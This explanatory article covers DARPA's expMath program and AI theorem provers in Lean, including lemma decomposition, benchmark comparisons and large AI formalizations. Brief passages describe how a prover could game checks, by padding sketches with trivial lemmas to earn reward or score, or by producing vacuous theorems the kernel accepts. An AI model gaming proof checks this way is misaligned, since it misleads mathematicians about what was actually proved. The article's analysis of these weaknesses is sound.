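The GENIUS team wants to train AI on how experts reach a proof, including their failed attempts and the ways they tried to split up the problem. Papers usually present only the argument that worked, so a model trained on them gets few examples of mathematicians deciding an approach is hopeless, or returning to one later, as Wiles did when he repaired his proof with an idea he had abandoned three years earlier. The team also plans to write out the steps experts normally skip and turn them into modules the AI can reuse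 in other proofs.

The difficulty is getting enough data. Mathematicians seldom keep careful records of their failed attempts, and the University of Maryland's announcement gives no figure for how many the team expects to collect. AI systems produce plenty of attempts that Lean rejects, but many contain errors that no expert would make, so a model learns less about expert judgment from them.

### Papers that acknowledge the program

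At least eight papers from June to November 2026 acknowledge support from expMath, six from the NYU project. That is few for 13 teams, though the contracts had been running for only about eight months. None of the eight is a TA2 team's evaluation of TA1 systems.

The most substantial paper is *Beyond the Library* (2026), which DARPA supported in part. It presents Theo, a system of AI agents that together translate a research paper into Lean. Each agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running code, and respond to the results. One agent splits a long proof into smaller lemmas, which the system then formalizes, splitting them again where necessary.

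Theo's designers borrowed two habits from software engineering. The first is building complicated mathematical objects out of smaller definitions, as programmers build large programs out of simple components. The second is testing. Programmers write unit tests to check that code gives the right answer in easy cases, and Theo proves small additional lemmas to check its definitions in a similar way. For example, someone who had defined "prime" in Lean could check the definition by proving that 7 is prime and 9 is not. Such tests are useful because the kernel can't detect a wrong definition.

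The researchers tried Theo on problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, and on research papers. It formalized the main theorems of seven papers, five of them from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Two of the STOC proofs need no axioms beyond Lean's own.

The other five proofs need extra axioms, which are convenient when a paper relies on an earlier theorem that nobody has formalized. But Lean has checked only that the main theorem holds if these axioms are true, so someone still has to check them.

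Theo also found a gap in a published STOC proof. Reviewers presumably read the proof and missed the gap, which is easy to do in a long paper. Theo's find is good evidence that such a system can help with refereeing, even if it never proposes a new idea.

Seven papers show that Theo can handle some research mathematics, but not how often it would succeed on papers picked at random. Much of the work was probably under way before DARPA's money arrived, since it appeared only three months after the contracts began.

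*Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026), another DARPA-funded paper, addresses the same weakness as Theo's test lemmas do. A Lean statement is semantically equivalent to the original if it means the same thing.

The NYU team has built its own tool. *Lea* (2026), a November paper co-authored by Silva, describes an agent that formalizes mathematics in Lean under a mathematician's control. Mathematicians in the project seem to have been using it already. *Symmetric Kahane–Salem–Zygmund Inequalities and the Supremum Norm* (2026), which appeared in September, reports that its authors used the "LEA Prover" to check several proofs and the results those proofs depend on, compare different ways of stating results, and help with typesetting. They verified its output themselves.

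One of these authors, Eduardo Teixeira of Oklahoma State University, helps lead the NYU project. A working mathematician on the team is useful to a tool's developers, but Teixeira is hardly an independent judge of the tool.

Teixeira and Daniel Pellegrino worked on all five of the project's pure mathematics papers, which appeared in September and October. Three concern the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality, which limits the combined size of a polynomial's coefficients based on the largest value the polynomial can take. For example, if x and y can be any complex numbers of size at most 1, the largest size of 3x + 4y is 7, the sum of its coefficients. In polynomials of higher degree, terms can partly cancel whatever values the variables take, so the relation is harder to work out.

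Three of the five papers acknowledge some help from OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Rigidity of Exact Contractivity in the Complex Polynomial Bohnenblust–Hille Inequality* (2026) reports using it for exploratory calculations, consistency checks and editing. *Hardy–Littlewood Constants Beyond Polarization* (2026) and *Typical Bohnenblust–Hille Ratios* (2026) report using a version called ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to test the authors' ideas. All three papers say the main ideas were the authors' own.

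This assistance is useful but falls well short of a co-author that proposes and proves lemmas. The papers include no estimate of how much time the AI saved, so they can't show whether the program is speeding up mathematics. They do show that researchers in a DARPA project will use a commercial model when it suits them.

### The companies at the kickoff

More than 130 people attended the kickoff, including winners of the Fields Medal and the Turing Award, the best-known prizes in mathematics and computer science. Five companies that work on AI for mathematics or formal reasoning gave presentations: Harmonic, Axiom, Principia Labs, Math Inc. and Logical Intelligence.

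These companies are not among the 13 teams, which UCLA describes as university-based. DARPA introduces the companies' talks as "complementary approaches from industry", and most of the talks were about how a company's technology could be relevant to the funded researchers. DARPA says that posting the material doesn't imply endorsement. The solicitation allows companies to work for a team as subcontractors, but in March 2026 HigherGov listed no subcontracts under UCLA's award.

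The companies have much more money than the teams. The three awards with known values average about $3.4 million. If the other 10 are similar, the program will cost about $44 million over three years, though the true figure could be quite different. Harmonic alone announced a $100 million funding round in July 2025, the month proposals to DARPA were due.

Large AI companies spend even more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. UCLA's award comes to about $1.7 million a year, which HigherGov estimates is enough for eight full-time staff, but it is far too little to train a leading language model from scratch.

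DARPA lets the teams use any family of AI systems, so they can build on commercial or freely available models and spend their money on the parts specific to mathematics. Their systems should then improve whenever the underlying models do. But a team could spend two years building a pipeline, only for a company to release a model that does the same job without it. This could easily happen, given how much AI systems improved between DARPA's first notice in February 2025 and the Fermat formalization in September 2026.

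A small public program is more likely to be worth its cost if it does work that companies have less reason to do. Companies publish some of their methods and results, but they choose which successes to announce, and their customers may not need proofs that mathematicians can learn from. DARPA asked TA2 bidders to explain how others could use their evaluation systems after the program ends. If those systems are good, outside researchers could also use them to test commercial models on lemmas the companies did not choose.

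## Breaking a theorem into lemmas

Decomposition starts with a theorem T. In its solicitation, DARPA defines the task as positing lemmas "that, if true, prove a theorem". A system therefore has to propose statements L1, L2, …, Ln for which

L1 and L2 and … and Ln together imply T.

By itself this condition is too weak. A single lemma identical to T satisfies it, but proving that lemma is as hard as proving T. The lemma "0 = 1" satisfies it too, because in standard logic a false statement implies everything. A useful decomposition needs lemmas that someone can prove, which rules out false ones, and each should be easier to prove than T. DARPA would also like them to be general enough to use in other problems.

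How easy a lemma is depends on the person or machine trying to prove it and the tools they have. Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem by proving a statement about elliptic curves, which Ribet had shown would imply the theorem. Logically, the statement was at least as hard as the theorem, since any proof of it also proved the theorem. But mathematicians had many more tools for elliptic curves than for the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, so they had somewhere to start.

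### An example with prime numbers

An odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. The primes 3, 7, 11, 19 and 23 all leave remainder 3, and the theorem to prove is that there are infinitely many like them. Three lemmas about positive whole numbers and division by 4 are enough to prove it.

*Lemma A.* A product of numbers that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1. Two such numbers have the form 4a + 1 and 4b + 1, and

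(4a + 1)(4b + 1) = 4(4ab + a + b) + 1.

For a longer product, multiply in one factor at a time.

*Lemma B.* Any number that leaves remainder 3 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3. Such a number is odd, so its prime factors are odd and each leaves remainder 1 or 3. If they all left remainder 1, the number would too, by Lemma A.

*Lemma C.* For any primes p1, …, pk, the number N = 4·p1···pk − 1 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and none of those primes divides it. Both claims hold because N is one less than a multiple of 4 and one less than a multiple of each prime.

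Suppose we have a finite list of all the primes that leave remainder 3. Lemma C turns the list into a number N. By Lemma B, N has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3, and by Lemma C that factor isn't on the list, so no finite list is complete. For example, if the list is 3, 7 and 11, then N = 4 × 231 − 1 = 923 = 13 × 71. Here 13 leaves remainder 1, but 71 leaves remainder 3 and isn't on the list.

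Each lemma takes a few lines to prove. The difficult part is thinking of N. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes multiplies the primes together and adds 1, but 4·p1···pk + 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so Lemma B would not apply to it. A person or machine that tried this first would have to notice the problem and subtract 1 instead.

Two of the lemmas, A and C, still hold if we replace 4 with any larger number m. The number m·p1···pk − 1 always leaves remainder m − 1 when divided by m, and none of the primes divides it.

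Lemma B fails when the divisor is 5. The number 27 leaves remainder 2, but its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3. Lemma C now produces numbers that leave remainder 4, and Lemma B fails for those too. For example, 14 leaves remainder 4, but its prime factors, 2 and 7, both leave remainder 2. The argument works for 3, 4 and 6 because the prime factors then have only two possible remainders, one of which is 1.

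There are infinitely many primes that leave remainder 4 when divided by 5. In 1837 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet proved a theorem that covers every divisor, using quite different methods. Splitting the proof into lemmas still helps anyone trying to extend it, because they can see which part to replace.

### The prove-and-split loop

Many AI provers now decompose theorems in much the same way. *AuXSpec* (2026), which applies the method to descriptions of what a program should do, calls it "a widely adopted strategy for formal proofs". A language model first writes a proof in ordinary prose. It then produces a sketch in Lean, which states each lemma formally but leaves a gap where its proof should go. The word `sorry` marks a gap, as here for Lemma B:

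```lean
theorem lemma_B (n : Nat) (hn : n % 4 = 3) :
    ∃ p : Nat, Nat.Prime p ∧ p ∣ n ∧ p % 4 = 3 := by
  sorry
```

The expression `n % 4` means the remainder when n is divided by 4, and ∃ means "there is". Lean lets a proof use lemmas that haven't been proved yet, so the system can check that Lemmas B and C imply the theorem before proving either of them. The agents in *Turing Agent* (2026) aren't allowed to start work on any lemma until Lean has verified this step. If the check fails, the model revises the sketch before any effort is wasted on lemmas that wouldn't have helped.

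Next the system tries to prove each lemma. If it can't prove Lemma B, it treats Lemma B as a theorem in its own right and splits it again, perhaps into Lemma A and the fact that an odd number has only odd prime factors. The whole procedure looks like this:

```text
prove(T, depth):
    try to prove T directly; if Lean accepts a proof, return it
    if depth has reached the limit, return failure
    repeat a few times:
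        write a proof of T in prose
        turn it into a Lean sketch with lemmas L1, ..., Ln
        if Lean rejects "L1, ..., Ln imply T", revise the sketch
        if some lemma looks false, revise the sketch
        run prove(Li, depth + 1) for each lemma Li
        if every lemma now has a proof, combine them and return the result
    return failure
```

*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed version of this loop. The system combines a general language model, which reasons in prose and writes the sketches, with a smaller model that specializes in Lean proofs. It also searches Mathlib for theorems that might help. The smaller model makes four attempts at the theorem and, if they fail, four at each lemma in the sketch. For any lemma still without a proof, the general model judges whether the lemma is true and then tries to write a short proof itself. It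 gives up on a failed proof of more than 30 lines, because a proof that long suggests the lemma needs splitting.

The order of these steps saves money. The specialist is cheap to run, and when it proves a lemma, there is no need to run the larger model to judge whether the lemma is true.

When a split fails, an agent can still use the parts it has proved. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), which is about proving that computer tasks meet their deadlines, gives an example in which an agent splits a lemma into two parts and proves only one. The agent keeps that proof, splits the other part into two smaller statements and proves both. It then checks that all the pieces fit together.

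### False lemmas, hard lemmas and too many lemmas

Lean's check on the sketch doesn't show that the lemmas are true, so a system can spend hours trying to prove a false one. Varambally and colleagues found that some lemmas lacked a necessary assumption and that others failed because of Lean's conventions. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The lemma (a − b) + b = a is therefore false when a is 2 and b is 3.

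One remedy is to try to disprove each lemma as well as prove it. ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok, does this in the prover it describes in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025). If the system disproves a lemma, it revises the sketch. While training the model that writes the sketches, the researchers found that having a language model look for a refutation in prose took less computation than running a theorem prover. But a prose refutation may be wrong, which can lead the system to discard a true lemma.

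Systems can also learn from failed attempts. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), a system of agents refuted a candidate lemma before trying to prove it. It also backtracked 52 times and recorded the reason each time so that later plans wouldn't repeat the mistake.

A true lemma can still be useless if it is as hard as the theorem. In the example above, the lemma "For every number, there is a larger prime that leaves remainder 3" would only restate the theorem. Hilbert's instructions require every lemma to be simpler than the original problem, but the model can still produce one that isn't.

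ByteDance trained its sketch model to avoid such lemmas. It defines a sketch as valuable if the lemmas are valid and the hardest is strictly easier than the theorem. During training, the reward was +1 if the sketch had at least three lemmas, passed Lean's check and received a quality score of at least 0.7 from another language model. Otherwise the reward was −1. The minimum of three stops the model from submitting the theorem as its only lemma. The model could still submit two trivial lemmas and a third as hard as the theorem, so the method depends on how well the judging model assesses difficulty.

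Repeated splitting can also produce more lemmas than a system can handle. If every split produces five lemmas, five levels of splitting produce 5⁵ = 3,125 lemmas at the lowest level. The system must also prove every lemma in a split. If it has a 90 percent chance of proving each of ten lemmas, and the chances are independent, it will prove all ten only about 35 percent of the time.

Hilbert stops after five levels, but its hardest problems still took more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The provers in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also have stopping rules, so that failed branches can't use unlimited computing power.

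If a system stores its lemmas as a graph, like a blueprint, different branches of the argument can use the same lemma, and the system proves it only once. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving*, seven of the statements that the system set out to prove later served as lemmas for others.

A system with several unfinished proofs must also decide which to continue. Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *ProofEvolve*, give each statement a score between 0 and 1:

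- A statement with a complete proof scores 1.
- A statement with no proof and no split scores 0.
- Any other statement gets the average score of the lemmas in its best split.

If a theorem has three lemmas and the system has proved two, the theorem scores 2/3. If the system then splits the remaining lemma into two parts and proves one, that lemma scores 1/2 and the theorem scores (1 + 1 + 1/2)/3 = 5/6.

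Averaging the scores of the lemmas gives the system credit for partial progress, while Lean's check of the whole theorem only passes or fails. But the average weights all lemmas equally. If a system split a theorem into nine trivial lemmas and a reworded version of the theorem, then proved only the trivial ones, it would score 0.9 without making real progress.

### From tree search to lemma-based provers

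Earlier provers often worked one step at a time. In a tree search, a language model suggests several tactics for the current goal and Lean applies each one. The prover then picks a promising result and repeats the process. The possibilities multiply at every step, as in chess. The solicitation cites HyperTree Proof Search, a 2022 system, as an example of tree search.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) lists HyperTree's score as 41 percent on the test half of miniF2F, whose 488 problems come mostly from high-school competitions and exercises.

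DARPA also cites work on curriculum learning, in which a model practices on easy problems before harder ones. In a related method, expert iteration, the prover attempts many problems, and researchers train the next version on the proofs that the proof assistant accepts. This works only if the prover can already solve some of the problems, so researchers need a supply of problems that are just within its ability.

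For recursion, the solicitation cites the 2024 paper *Proving Theorems Recursively*, which finds an outline with gaps and then fills the gaps level by level. An earlier system, Draft, Sketch, and Prove, also had a language model write the outline but used an older automatic tool to fill in the steps. It could split a theorem only once, so a single step too hard for the tool would stop the proof.

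The Chinese company DeepSeek used decomposition to produce training data for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which it released in April 2025. A large general model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote proof sketches, and a much smaller prover tried to prove the lemmas. The researchers selected problems that the small prover couldn't solve whole but whose lemmas it had all proved. They joined these proofs, added DeepSeek-V3's reasoning and trained the new model on the results. The lemmas also served as easier practice problems.

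Early in training, the new model's proofs often left out lemmas from its plan, so Ren and colleagues penalized those proofs. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that needed several steps. The finished model proved 88.9 percent of the miniF2F test problems, but only 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from the Putnam competition.

ByteDance's prover, described in *Seed-Prover* (July 2025), writes lemmas before the main proof and stores the ones it proves in a pool that later attempts can use. In the setting that uses the most compute, it starts by generating about 5,000 conjectures about the problem instead of a plan, and tries to prove or disprove each one. For a problem about an unknown function, a conjecture might be that the function is increasing or periodic. After several days the pool contains thousands of facts, and the system picks a few hundred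 to help with the main proof.

The system chooses lemmas based on their relevance, the length of their proofs and how often its attempts to prove them succeeded. The researchers found that lemmas with low success rates were often crucial to the final proof. Scores like the one in ProofEvolve could therefore be misleading, because the last lemma may contain most of the difficulty.

*Aristotle* (2025), from Harmonic, describes a prover that still uses tree search, building a proof one step at a time with informal reasoning as a guide. Harmonic's researchers note that step-by-step provers and provers that write whole proofs had alternated in the lead on other benchmarks. Both Aristotle and Seed-Prover reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, though Seed-Prover finished one proof after the deadline.

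More recent systems divide the work in different ways. In *MerLean-Prover* (2026), one agent can edit the plan, another can edit the Lean code, and a third can only answer true-or-false questions about the work. Depending on the results, the system accepts a proof, tries the same statement again or changes the plan.

Much of the technology existed before expMath's teams started work in March 2026. Machines could already split a theorem, prove the parts and reassemble them, so the teams' task is to make them find better lemmas, on harder mathematics.

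### What splitting adds

Several groups have compared their provers with and without the extra work on lemmas.

| System | Problems | Without | With | Equal computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert | miniF2F, 244 | 75% | 99% | No |
| Seed-Prover | PutnamBench, 657 | 31% | 50% | No |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | PutnamBench, 660 | 54% | 88% | No |
| ProofEvolve | 60 competition problems | 18% | 53% | Yes |

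Hilbert's figures exaggerate the effect. The 75 percent is the specialist prover's score on its own with four attempts per problem. With 8,192 attempts, it reached 92.2 percent, so extra computing power accounts for much of the full system's lead. The full system also uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong general model from Google.

The two ByteDance comparisons have a similar weakness. The provers can write lemmas even in the settings that use less computing power, and the settings that work on difficult lemmas separately also use more computing power. Seed-Prover 1.5's full system had up to ten days on an Nvidia H20 chip for each PutnamBench problem.

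ProofEvolve provides the best evidence that breaking a theorem into lemmas helps. When Ye and colleagues removed decomposition and kept the computing power the same, the number of problems solved fell from 32 to 11 out of 60. The sample is small, but a drop of two-thirds is unlikely to be due to chance.

Splitting a theorem into lemmas doesn't help much if the model proposes poor ones. Hilbert solved 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the sketches. When Varambally and colleagues replaced Gemini with gpt-oss-120b, a weaker model from OpenAI, Hilbert solved 88. The specialist prover alone had solved 86 of 644 on an earlier version of the benchmark, so the same loop brought almost no benefit with the weaker model. This gives the program's teams a reason to spend more effort on how their systems choose lemmas than on how they organize the agents.

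There is less evidence for DARPA's hope that machine-made lemmas will help with later problems. Ye and colleagues built a library from 5,546 of their prover's own proofs and tested it on 744 theorems that weren't among its sources. With the library, the prover solved roughly 30 more theorems, a gain of about four percentage points. Lemmas picked at random from the library gave no improvement.

The gain is modest, but it shows that old proofs can help with new problems if the system retrieves the right ones. Ye and colleagues also point out that storing lemmas, as the earlier system LEGO-Prover did, doesn't guarantee that later proofs will use them.

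Existing lemmas can help too. When Hilbert could search Mathlib, it solved slightly more problems and needed an average of 548 calls to its general model for each problem that required splitting, compared with 862 without the search. DARPA expects some lemmas to come from earlier work and others to be new.

Most of these tests use competition problems, which, unlike research problems, have known solutions and rarely require reading recent papers. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 80 percent of a set of graduate-level problems but only 33 percent of a set at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond. In December 2025 its developers wrote that it could not yet make significant mathematical contributions comparable to those of human experts. They thought a system would first have to find the most relevant papers, build proofs on them and formalize both the papers and the new results.

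### Inventing new definitions

DARPA uses "lemma" broadly enough to include definitions, and a good definition can be more useful than any single lemma. In 1801 Carl Friedrich Gauss published a systematic arithmetic of remainders. To multiply two remainders, one multiplies them as usual and keeps only the remainder of the result. With this definition, Lemma A becomes 1 × 1 = 1. The definition also makes it easy to see why Lemma B fails for the divisor 5. Since 2 × 2 = 4, two factors with remainder 2 can produce a number with remainder 4.

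Dirichlet's proof needed a further idea. He defined functions that assign a complex number to each remainder and preserve multiplication. These functions, now called characters, let him separate the primes by remainder for any divisor. Nobody would arrive at characters just by splitting his theorem into smaller statements about primes and remainders.

The prove-and-split loop is little help with this kind of invention. Lean can check a proof of a lemma or of its negation, but a definition makes no claim to prove or disprove, so Lean can check only that it is well formed. Mathematicians learn whether a definition is good by using it. A good one shortens proofs, connects problems that had seemed unrelated or suggests new questions. Finding this out may take years, while the loop can prove or disprove a lemma within minutes.

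Hilbert forbids new definitions when it turns the gaps in a sketch into separate lemmas, which is sensible because a faulty definition could change what a lemma means. Seed-Prover's conjectures can be imaginative, but its published examples use familiar concepts, such as whether a function is increasing. ProofEvolve makes lemmas more general by replacing particular objects with variables, which is useful but doesn't create new concepts.

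Some systems do write definitions. Theo, a partly DARPA-funded system for formalizing papers, has to express a paper's concepts in Lean, but the concepts come from the paper. The program-verification system in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* can add helper definitions to the code it is working on, but it applies recursive splitting only to theorems and lemmas. A helper that makes one program easier to verify is also a much smaller invention than Dirichlet's characters.

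In a February 2026 talk, *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, Shafto described AI mathematics up to that point as "largely 'hammer and chisel' efforts". The phrase alludes to Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt much of algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s. Grothendieck compared a hard problem to a nut, which one can crack with a hammer and chisel or soak in water until the shell softens. He preferred the second approach, developing a general theory with many new definitions until the original problem became almost routine. Shafto's next slide cites an essay on this approach, "The Rising Sea".

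The experiments above can't show whether a machine could work in Grothendieck's way, because their scores count solved problems and give no separate credit for new concepts. DARPA's evaluators could begin to test this by removing a definition from a textbook, as they plan to do with lemmas, and seeing whether a system proposes an equivalent one. That would show only whether the system can rediscover a concept that mathematicians already value. A harder test would be whether mathematicians choose to use a machine's own definition in their proofs.

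## Translating between ordinary mathematics and Lean

A prover can't start on a theorem until someone has stated it in Lean, and mathematicians learn little from the resulting proof unless they can read it. In his February 2026 talk, Shafto listed four challenges for automating this translation on a large scale: making sure the Lean statement means the same as the original, supplying the steps that mathematicians leave out, making sure the accepted proof proves what it appears to prove, and producing a version that mathematicians can read.

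### Does the Lean statement mean the same thing?

Lemma A from the prime-number example concerns numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Their product also leaves remainder 1. One way to write this in Lean is:

```lean
theorem lemma_A (l : List Nat)
    (h : ∀ n ∈ l, n % 4 = 1) : l.prod % 4 = 1 := by
  sorry
```

Here `l` is a list of natural numbers, `l.prod` is their product, and `h` is the assumption that every n in the list leaves remainder 1. Even this short translation requires deciding what the product of an empty list is, which nobody has to do in English. Lean defines it as 1, which leaves remainder 1, so the lemma holds in that case too.

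Now suppose that a model leaves out the condition that n is in the list:

```lean
theorem lemma_A_wrong (l : List Nat)
    (h : ∀ n : Nat, n % 4 = 1) : l.prod % 4 = 1 :=
  h l.prod
```

The assumption is now that every natural number leaves remainder 1, which is false, since 2 leaves remainder 2. The kernel still accepts the theorem, and the proof takes one step, which applies the assumption to the product. But nobody can use the theorem, because nobody can prove the assumption. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. A prover could also use the same assumption to show that the product leaves remainder 3.

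Lean's conventions cause other mistakes. The rule that 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers can make a true lemma false or a false claim provable. For example, no two different numbers have a difference of zero, but a prover working with Lean's natural numbers can answer 2 and 3, and the kernel will accept the proof. Stating the problem for integers, where 2 − 3 is −1, avoids this.

Errors in definitions are harder to spot, because the theorem itself can look perfect. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, give a good example of how much a short statement can depend on. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that a certain regular arrangement, the E8 lattice, is the densest way to pack equal balls in eight dimensions. In Lean her theorem takes two lines:

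```lean
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density := ...
```

The left side is the greatest density any packing in eight dimensions can reach. To know what "density" means here, a reader has to look up the definition of a packing, which consists of a set of centers and a separation, the minimum distance between them. Each ball's radius is half the separation.

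Suppose the team had forgotten to halve the distance between centers. The nearest centers in the E8 packing are √2 apart, and every point in the space is within distance 1 of some center, so balls of radius √2 would cover the whole space. The density of E8 would then be 1, the maximum possible. The two lines above would look exactly the same, and the theorem would still be true and far easier to prove, but it would have nothing to do with packing because the balls would overlap.

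Back-translation can catch such mistakes. A model without access to the original turns the Lean statement into prose, and a person or another model compares the result with the original. This would probably expose `lemma_A_wrong`, because the prose would begin "Suppose that every natural number leaves remainder 1." It is less reliable for subtraction, since `a - b` naturally becomes "a minus b" in English. It would also miss the wrong radius unless the model translated the definitions.

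When other results depend on a theorem, Shafto proposes having a system derive consequences from the Lean version and compare them with those mathematicians have stated. For the list 5, 9, the correct Lemma A implies that 45 leaves remainder 1. The vacuous version implies nothing about 45 until someone proves that every number leaves remainder 1. For sphere packing, Viazovska's paper gives the density of E8 as π⁴/384, or about 25 percent. Nobody could prove this density with the wrong radius.

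According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran this kind of test on the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, checking whether he could use it to prove other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. Famous problems have many known equivalents, but a minor lemma from the middle of a long formal proof may have no counterpart in any paper. Shafto suggests translating such lemmas into prose and working backward through the argument, which requires informalization to work first.

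Human review is still the most direct remedy, and it is practical when the statement is short and uses familiar definitions. Mathlib contained a statement of Fermat's last theorem before Claude proved it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that software confirmed that Claude's theorem matched this statement, so Claude could not have changed what it had to prove. Most new theorems aren't in Mathlib, so a mathematician who knows the subject and can read Lean has to check the statement and every unfamiliar definition behind it.

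Reviewers don't have to check every intermediate lemma in this way. If the final statement and its definitions are right, the kernel's check is enough to establish the result, even if some lemmas have misleading names. Mislabeled lemmas do matter to anyone who wants to reuse them. Claude's Fermat proof contains about 29,500 theorems, and the platform it used stores a prose description of each. An error rate of 1 percent would leave about 295 wrong descriptions. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the actual rate, so outsiders can't yet tell how far to trust the descriptions.

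### Filling in the missing steps

The informal proof of Lemma A ends with the instruction to multiply in one factor at a time. In Lean this becomes a proof by induction. The prover shows that the lemma holds for the empty list, then that if it holds for a list, it also holds for that list with one more number added. AI provers usually handle gaps of this size easily, but a research paper has many gaps, and some are much larger.

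Shafto illustrated this with a slide on a result called Theorem 1.3, which shows 39 formal definitions and lemmas, compared with 19 in the whole paper, not counting equations. He didn't name the paper on that slide, but it is probably *On a conjecture of Marton*, which he had cited earlier in the talk and which volunteers formalized in 2023. If all 39 items belong to that one theorem, as the slide suggests, the whole paper would need more than twice as many definitions and lemmas in Lean as it has in print.

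He also proposed training systems by "progressive missing value prediction". Presumably a system would first fill in one missing piece of a formal proof, then practice on proofs with more and more pieces missing.

Some gaps exist because mathematicians leave out details that make no difference to them. Viazovska's proof uses a "magic" function built from integrals along paths in the complex plane. For the functions she used, any reasonable path between the same two endpoints gives the same answer, so she didn't have to choose one, but a Lean definition has to include a specific path.

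Hariharan and colleagues chose paths made of horizontal and vertical segments because Mathlib already had the theorem they needed for rectangles. A later step was more awkward, since it involved a path that touches the real line, where the functions aren't defined. The integral still makes sense because the functions shrink to zero as the path approaches the line, and a human reader might accept this step in a sentence. Formalizing it in Lean required a general theorem about integrals that nobody had added to the library, and the team had not formalized the argument when it handed the project over to an AI system.

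### Gauss, Aristotle and Claude

Gauss, a system from Math, Inc., took over. Math, Inc. was one of the companies that presented at the expMath kickoff. Gauss had already formalized the strong prime number theorem in September 2025. The ordinary prime number theorem estimates the number of primes below x as roughly x divided by its natural logarithm. The strong version also bounds the error in a more accurate estimate.

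Math, Inc. describes the result as about 25,000 lines of Lean with 1,100 theorems and definitions. Gauss wrote most of them, and people provided "targeted human scaffolding" and reviewed key lemmas. The company says this took a few weeks and replaced months or years of work. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how people formalized the prime number theorem with far less automation. Volunteers worked on pieces on weekends, and then a group at a workshop spent five eight-hour days on the remaining steps.

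Gauss started from much more human work on the eight-dimensional sphere-packing proof. Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska had begun the project in March 2024, and they and their colleagues had written a detailed blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean. Gauss completed the proof in five days in February 2026. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) cites the team's estimate that finishing the proof would otherwise have taken another six months.

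Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional version in two weeks. "In this case, we only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else," Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American. Gauss also searched the literature by itself. This result is more impressive than the eight-dimensional one, although the two proofs use similar techniques and Gauss could presumably reuse some of its earlier work.

Math, Inc. thanks expMath for its support, and Poiroux says the money was for developing Gauss, but neither gives an amount. The program has therefore funded at least one company as well as its 13 university-based teams.

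Harmonic's Aristotle began with much shorter problems, including those of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean could check its solutions, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted theirs in prose. Tudor Achim of Harmonic said that within the subjects Aristotle supports, "we actually do guarantee that there's no hallucinations," according to The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025). Lean can rule out a wrong proof, but it can't guarantee that Aristotle has understood the question, so Aristotle may give a valid proof of something else.

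Claude's Fermat proof, from August 2026, is far larger than any of these.

| Theorem | System | Lines of Lean | Time | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem | Gauss | 25,000 | A few weeks | Scaffolding and review |
| Sphere packing, 8 dimensions | Gauss | 60,000 | 5 days | Blueprint and 20,000 lines of code |
| Sphere packing, 24 dimensions | Gauss | 120,000 | 2 weeks | The published paper |
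| Fermat's last theorem | Claude | 13 million | 11 days | Occasional instructions, some existing code |

The times cover only the AI's work, so the five days leave out almost two years of preparation. Line count is also a poor measure of difficulty. Gauss's sphere-packing code for both dimensions reached 500,000 lines before Math, Inc. had Gauss shorten it to about 200,000.

Claude's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed. Its agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, moved them to Prove2Me, which his group had built. There, agents could look up what to prove next instead of remembering it. Peng occasionally gave instructions, such as to prove a theorem of Mazur's soon.

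Claude also built on work by people. Anthropic credits two earlier projects for 106 of the files, and the opening part follows the blueprint by Buzzard's group. The agents produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 460 for every line in the final proof. Few university teams could afford that, but more may be able to afford smaller projects. In three days, Anthropic researchers with three personal Claude subscriptions formalized Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

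In *Trust and the future of mathematics, software, and science*, Shafto wrote in April 2026 that "we are on the cusp of large-scale automatic formalization". By September, according to the blog Computational Complexity, the Fermat formalization "hardly caused a stir." DARPA's web page for the program still repeats the solicitation's verdict that translation is "exceedingly difficult". For translation into Lean, this is now out of date, at least when the proof is well understood and the team has enough computing power. These results are much weaker evidence about translation from Lean into ordinary mathematics.

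### Does an accepted proof prove what it appears to?

In Lean's usual editor, two blue check marks appear beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof. Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends relying on these marks in everyday work. But they can mislead, as this example shows:

```lean
theorem helper (n : Nat) : n % 4 = 1 := by
  sorry

theorem seven : 7 % 4 = 1 := helper 7
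```

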